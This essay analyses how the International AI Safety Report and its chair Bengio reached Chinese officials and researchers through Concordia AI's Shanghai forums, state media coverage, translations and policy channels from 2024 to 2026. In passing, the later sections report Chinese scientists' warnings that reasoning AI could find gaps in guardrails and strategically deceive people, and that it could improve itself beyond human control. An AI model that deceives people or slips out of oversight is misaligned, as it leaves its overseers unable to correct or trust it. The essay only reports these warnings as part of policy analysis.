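Concordia AI holds its forums during the World AI Conference, when many senior officials and scientists are already in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, gave opening remarks at the 2024 conference. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum took place on 5 July, less than two months after the interim report came out.

In its newsletter, Concordia AI (2024) says Bengio's talk summarised the interim report's key findings. He emphasised how far current technical methods fall short in reducing AI risks. To address this, he called for international cooperation, risk thresholds, early warning mechanisms and investment in AI that is safe by design.

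Those proposals go further than the report, which makes no policy recommendations. Because the talk combined a summary of the evidence with the chair's own advice, a listener who had not read the report could easily have thought it recommended all four measures.

The speakers included people whom a scientific report for policymakers ought to reach. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of Shanghai's city government, opened the forum and referred to the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the summit where the report began. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, presented its safety benchmark for AI models. Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Lab said the lab was helping to write a standard for evaluating generative AI safety. If these speakers stayed for Bengio's talk, people who design Chinese safety tests heard the report's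 findings from its chair.

Companies had a smaller part, and Concordia AI's account lists no speaker from a Chinese AI company. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, was by then at Tsinghua University. Company employees may have been in the audience, but that would be less involvement than speaking or helping to plan the event.

The speakers included Zhang, Yi Zeng and Ng, three of the four people from mainland institutions who worked on the interim report. Ng moderated a discussion on international cooperation. Concordia AI summarises what Zhang and Zeng said about AI risks but does not connect their remarks to the report.

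It also doesn't record any direct response to Bengio's presentation. On one panel, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab, Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of California, Berkeley agreed that existing alignment techniques, which developers use to make models behave as intended, could not ensure safety. This was close to Bengio's main point, but the panellists study these weaknesses themselves, so their agreement doesn't show that the report persuaded them.

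Zhang Linghan, a law professor who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, questioned the assumption in much Western work that AI should be governed according to its risks. She argued that this approach has limitations and that China was pursuing a strategy based on values instead. She wanted to distinguish immediate risks from uncertain future ones. She also called China a "leading follower" in AI, which in her view meant that its rules had to help the technology develop as well as assign legal responsibility. Better evidence about severe risks would not by itself answer these concerns, because they are partly about what a government should prioritize.

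Concordia AI put recordings of the speeches on YouTube and described them in its English-language newsletter. China blocks YouTube, so the recordings and newsletter mainly helped foreigners follow the Chinese debate, and the event itself mattered more for people in China.

### The 2025 forum

The 2025 conference began on 26 July, six months after the first full edition of the report came out. Bengio appeared at larger events there than Concordia AI's forum. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue about the conference, he gave a keynote speech at the main forum, which had the political backing of several ministries. He also took part in a plenary session on development and safety, the first of the conference's flagship sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a government-backed coalition that presents itself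 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, organised that session. Concordia AI does not connect either appearance to the report.

Concordia AI also hosted an AI Safety and Governance Forum that year. By its own count, this was one of 16 forums on the subject at the conference, compared with 15 in 2024. Concordia AI posted a brief summary in Chinese on WeChat, which many Chinese organisations use to publish articles. A WeChat post reaches Chinese readers better than an English newsletter, but this doesn't establish that the forum or the post covered the report.

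Much of the work Concordia AI promoted at the conference was its own. It released surveys of AI safety in China and Singapore, and Shanghai AI Lab released a risk management framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" that a model should not cross and early warning indicators that show when it is getting close. At Concordia AI's forum a year earlier, Bengio had called for risk thresholds and early warning mechanisms, which may have influenced the framework.

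However, Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, had himself proposed yellow warning lines and red lines for AI at the 2024 conference, and developers in other countries had published similar frameworks. Bengio's presentation may have reinforced the idea, but the lab could have arrived at it without the report.

Concordia AI also co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Tsinghua University, Carnegie and Oxford research groups. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Private meetings like this one would be a natural place for Ng to explain the report's findings to Chinese experts, but they leave almost no public evidence, so a list of public events could understate what Concordia AI did.

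Officials at the conference supported a different scientific body, the UN's own panel on AI. The conference issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, which took a UN-centred approach and called for the panel's early launch. Supporting the UN's panel does not mean rejecting Bengio's report. The plan did not come directly from the central government, as Concordia AI points out, but it fits the Chinese government's general preference for working through the UN.

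### The 2026 forum

The conference had an even higher political profile in 2026, when President Xi Jinping attended for the first time. Concordia AI held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum on 19 July, five months after the report's second full edition came out. "Agentic" AI can carry out tasks with some independence, for instance by using software tools.

In its published takeaways from the forum, Concordia AI highlights contributions from Bengio, Zhou Bowen, Alondra Nelson, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations. The main subjects were open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The 2026 report has a section on open-weight models that would have been relevant to the discussion, but the speakers may not have used it.

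新华网, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, covered the event in *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026). According to the article, Bengio told the forum that AI's progress was increasingly concentrated in reasoning, programming, scientific research and autonomous action, and warned that safety measures might still improve more slowly than capabilities. The article introduces Bengio only as a Turing Award winner and does not mention the report, though his remarks would fit easily into a presentation of it.

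Concordia AI's own releases received more attention. The second version of its risk monitoring platform covered more than 80 models from 16 companies, and an accompanying database listed over 200 safety benchmarks. A draft study on how to respond to emergencies involving advanced AI was also released for comment at the forum. Tse called for a governance process that first sees the risks clearly, then prevents them systematically, and then coordinates the rules.

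These releases understandably made better news than a report from February, and they may also be more useful to Chinese developers. A company can use the monitoring platform to compare its models with its competitors', whereas the International AI Safety Report gives a general account of the evidence. The two can complement each other, since the report explains why a risk matters and the platform tracks how models perform on related tests.

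State television also reported on the forum in a short item, which the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) carried as *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). The item covered more than 20 experts and five new publications. The participants came from UN bodies, Chinese and foreign AI companies, think tanks and research institutes. They were a wider group than the 2024 speakers, particularly because they included leading Chinese companies. The item does not name Concordia AI or the report, so it publicised AI safety as a subject but not where to find the evidence.

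Companies also had practical reasons to pay attention to safety. Xie Yunpeng of Yunji, which supplies robots to hotels, told Xinhuanet that customers used to worry mainly about data leaks, but now also asked why an AI system had made a particular decision and whether they could trace the cause when something went wrong. These questions come from using AI agents in real businesses, and they could change a company's practices even if nobody there had heard of Bengio's report.

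### Chinese-language versions

The British government published a Chinese translation of the executive summary of the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues on its website on 18 February 2025, about three weeks after the English version. It added Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish translations the same day. With English, these are the six official languages of the United Nations, which suggests a general effort to reach governments rather than a plan aimed at China.

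The government did not name the translator of the summary, and there is no good reason to credit Concordia AI with the translation. Ng or a colleague could have translated it or checked its terminology, but when the secretariat thanked Concordia AI in that edition, it did not mention translation.

A translated summary is useful to busy officials, who were unlikely to read the whole report anyway. It is less useful to researchers and engineers, who need the detailed evidence and references. Many Chinese AI researchers read English papers, so language was probably a bigger barrier for officials and the general public.

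### Coverage without Concordia AI

Fudan University's centre for AI governance covered the 2026 report within weeks of its release. Liu and Yuan (2026) introduced it on 24 February in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, which linked to a longer article on WeChat. They asked what trends the report revealed and whether the world had become safer since the previous edition or faced a more complicated situation. In their subtitle, they present the problem as governing "the balance between risks and opportunities".

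This framing is a little broader than the report's own, since Bengio's team had narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks. It resembles how Chinese officials usually discuss AI, with development and safety as paired goals. Liu and Yuan also say that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled the report. This doesn't clearly distinguish the writers from the people whom governments nominated to comment, and could make the report seem more official than it is.

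Bengio could also reach Chinese audiences through other hosts. Two days before Concordia AI's 2026 forum, he spoke by video at a forum that Shanghai AI Lab organised under the guidance of China's science ministry. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes his warning that AI could be dangerous if people made reckless decisions or used it only for the benefit of a few. He urged countries to treat the misuse of AI as a security threat to all of humanity.

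Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the interim and 2025 reports, spoke at the same event. He said that the question about open models was how to release them, not whether to. He suggested two precautions:

- Developers should remove the most dangerous knowledge about pandemics from a model's training data, because a model can't easily forget it later.
- Cloud providers should check users' identities and give only trusted people access to high-risk capabilities.

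Like Bengio's proposals in 2024, these are his own recommendations, not the report's. 龙 and 王 do not mention his role or Bengio's in the report.

Chinese speakers at the forum made related arguments. Gao Xinbo, the president of Xidian University, said that developers could no longer rely on patches and external guardrails once AI could reason, plan and use tools, because it could find gaps in the protection and strategically deceive people. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) wanted to go beyond deterring misuse with laws and penalties. He proposed building limits into the algorithms and giving AI values that would make it unwilling to do harm, but said that both goals were still a long way off. By then, Bengio's 2024 message about inadequate safeguards was familiar in China, and Chinese scientists could explain it without referring to him.

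### Signs of influence on policy

Chinese officials and policy advisers increasingly discuss the same severe risks as the report. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. Later that month, Concordia AI covered the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the official standards committee.

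The timing makes it hard to credit the report with this trend. Chinese experts were working on these subjects before they could have read it. TC260 first warned about such risks in February 2024, three months before the interim report was published. The report may have influenced later statements.

Officials also heard about the risks directly from scientists, so those who took the warnings seriously might have done so without reading the report. According to Concordia AI, Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser to the 2026 report, met Chinese officials twice in July 2025. He met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo, with a group that included Andrew Yao, another of the report's advisers. He also met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI must remain under human control. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, gave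 a speech at the conference about AI systems improving themselves beyond human control.

Ideas from Bengio's report may also reach Chinese policy debates through Yi Zeng, who reviewed it. He co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose participants included people from Lenovo and the Cyber Security Association of China. People who work on both documents can spread ideas without citing them, but this overlap is weak evidence that a particular idea came from the report. A Chinese standard that cited the report, or a developer that changed its safety tests because of it, would be much stronger evidence. Whether any such cases exist is an open question.
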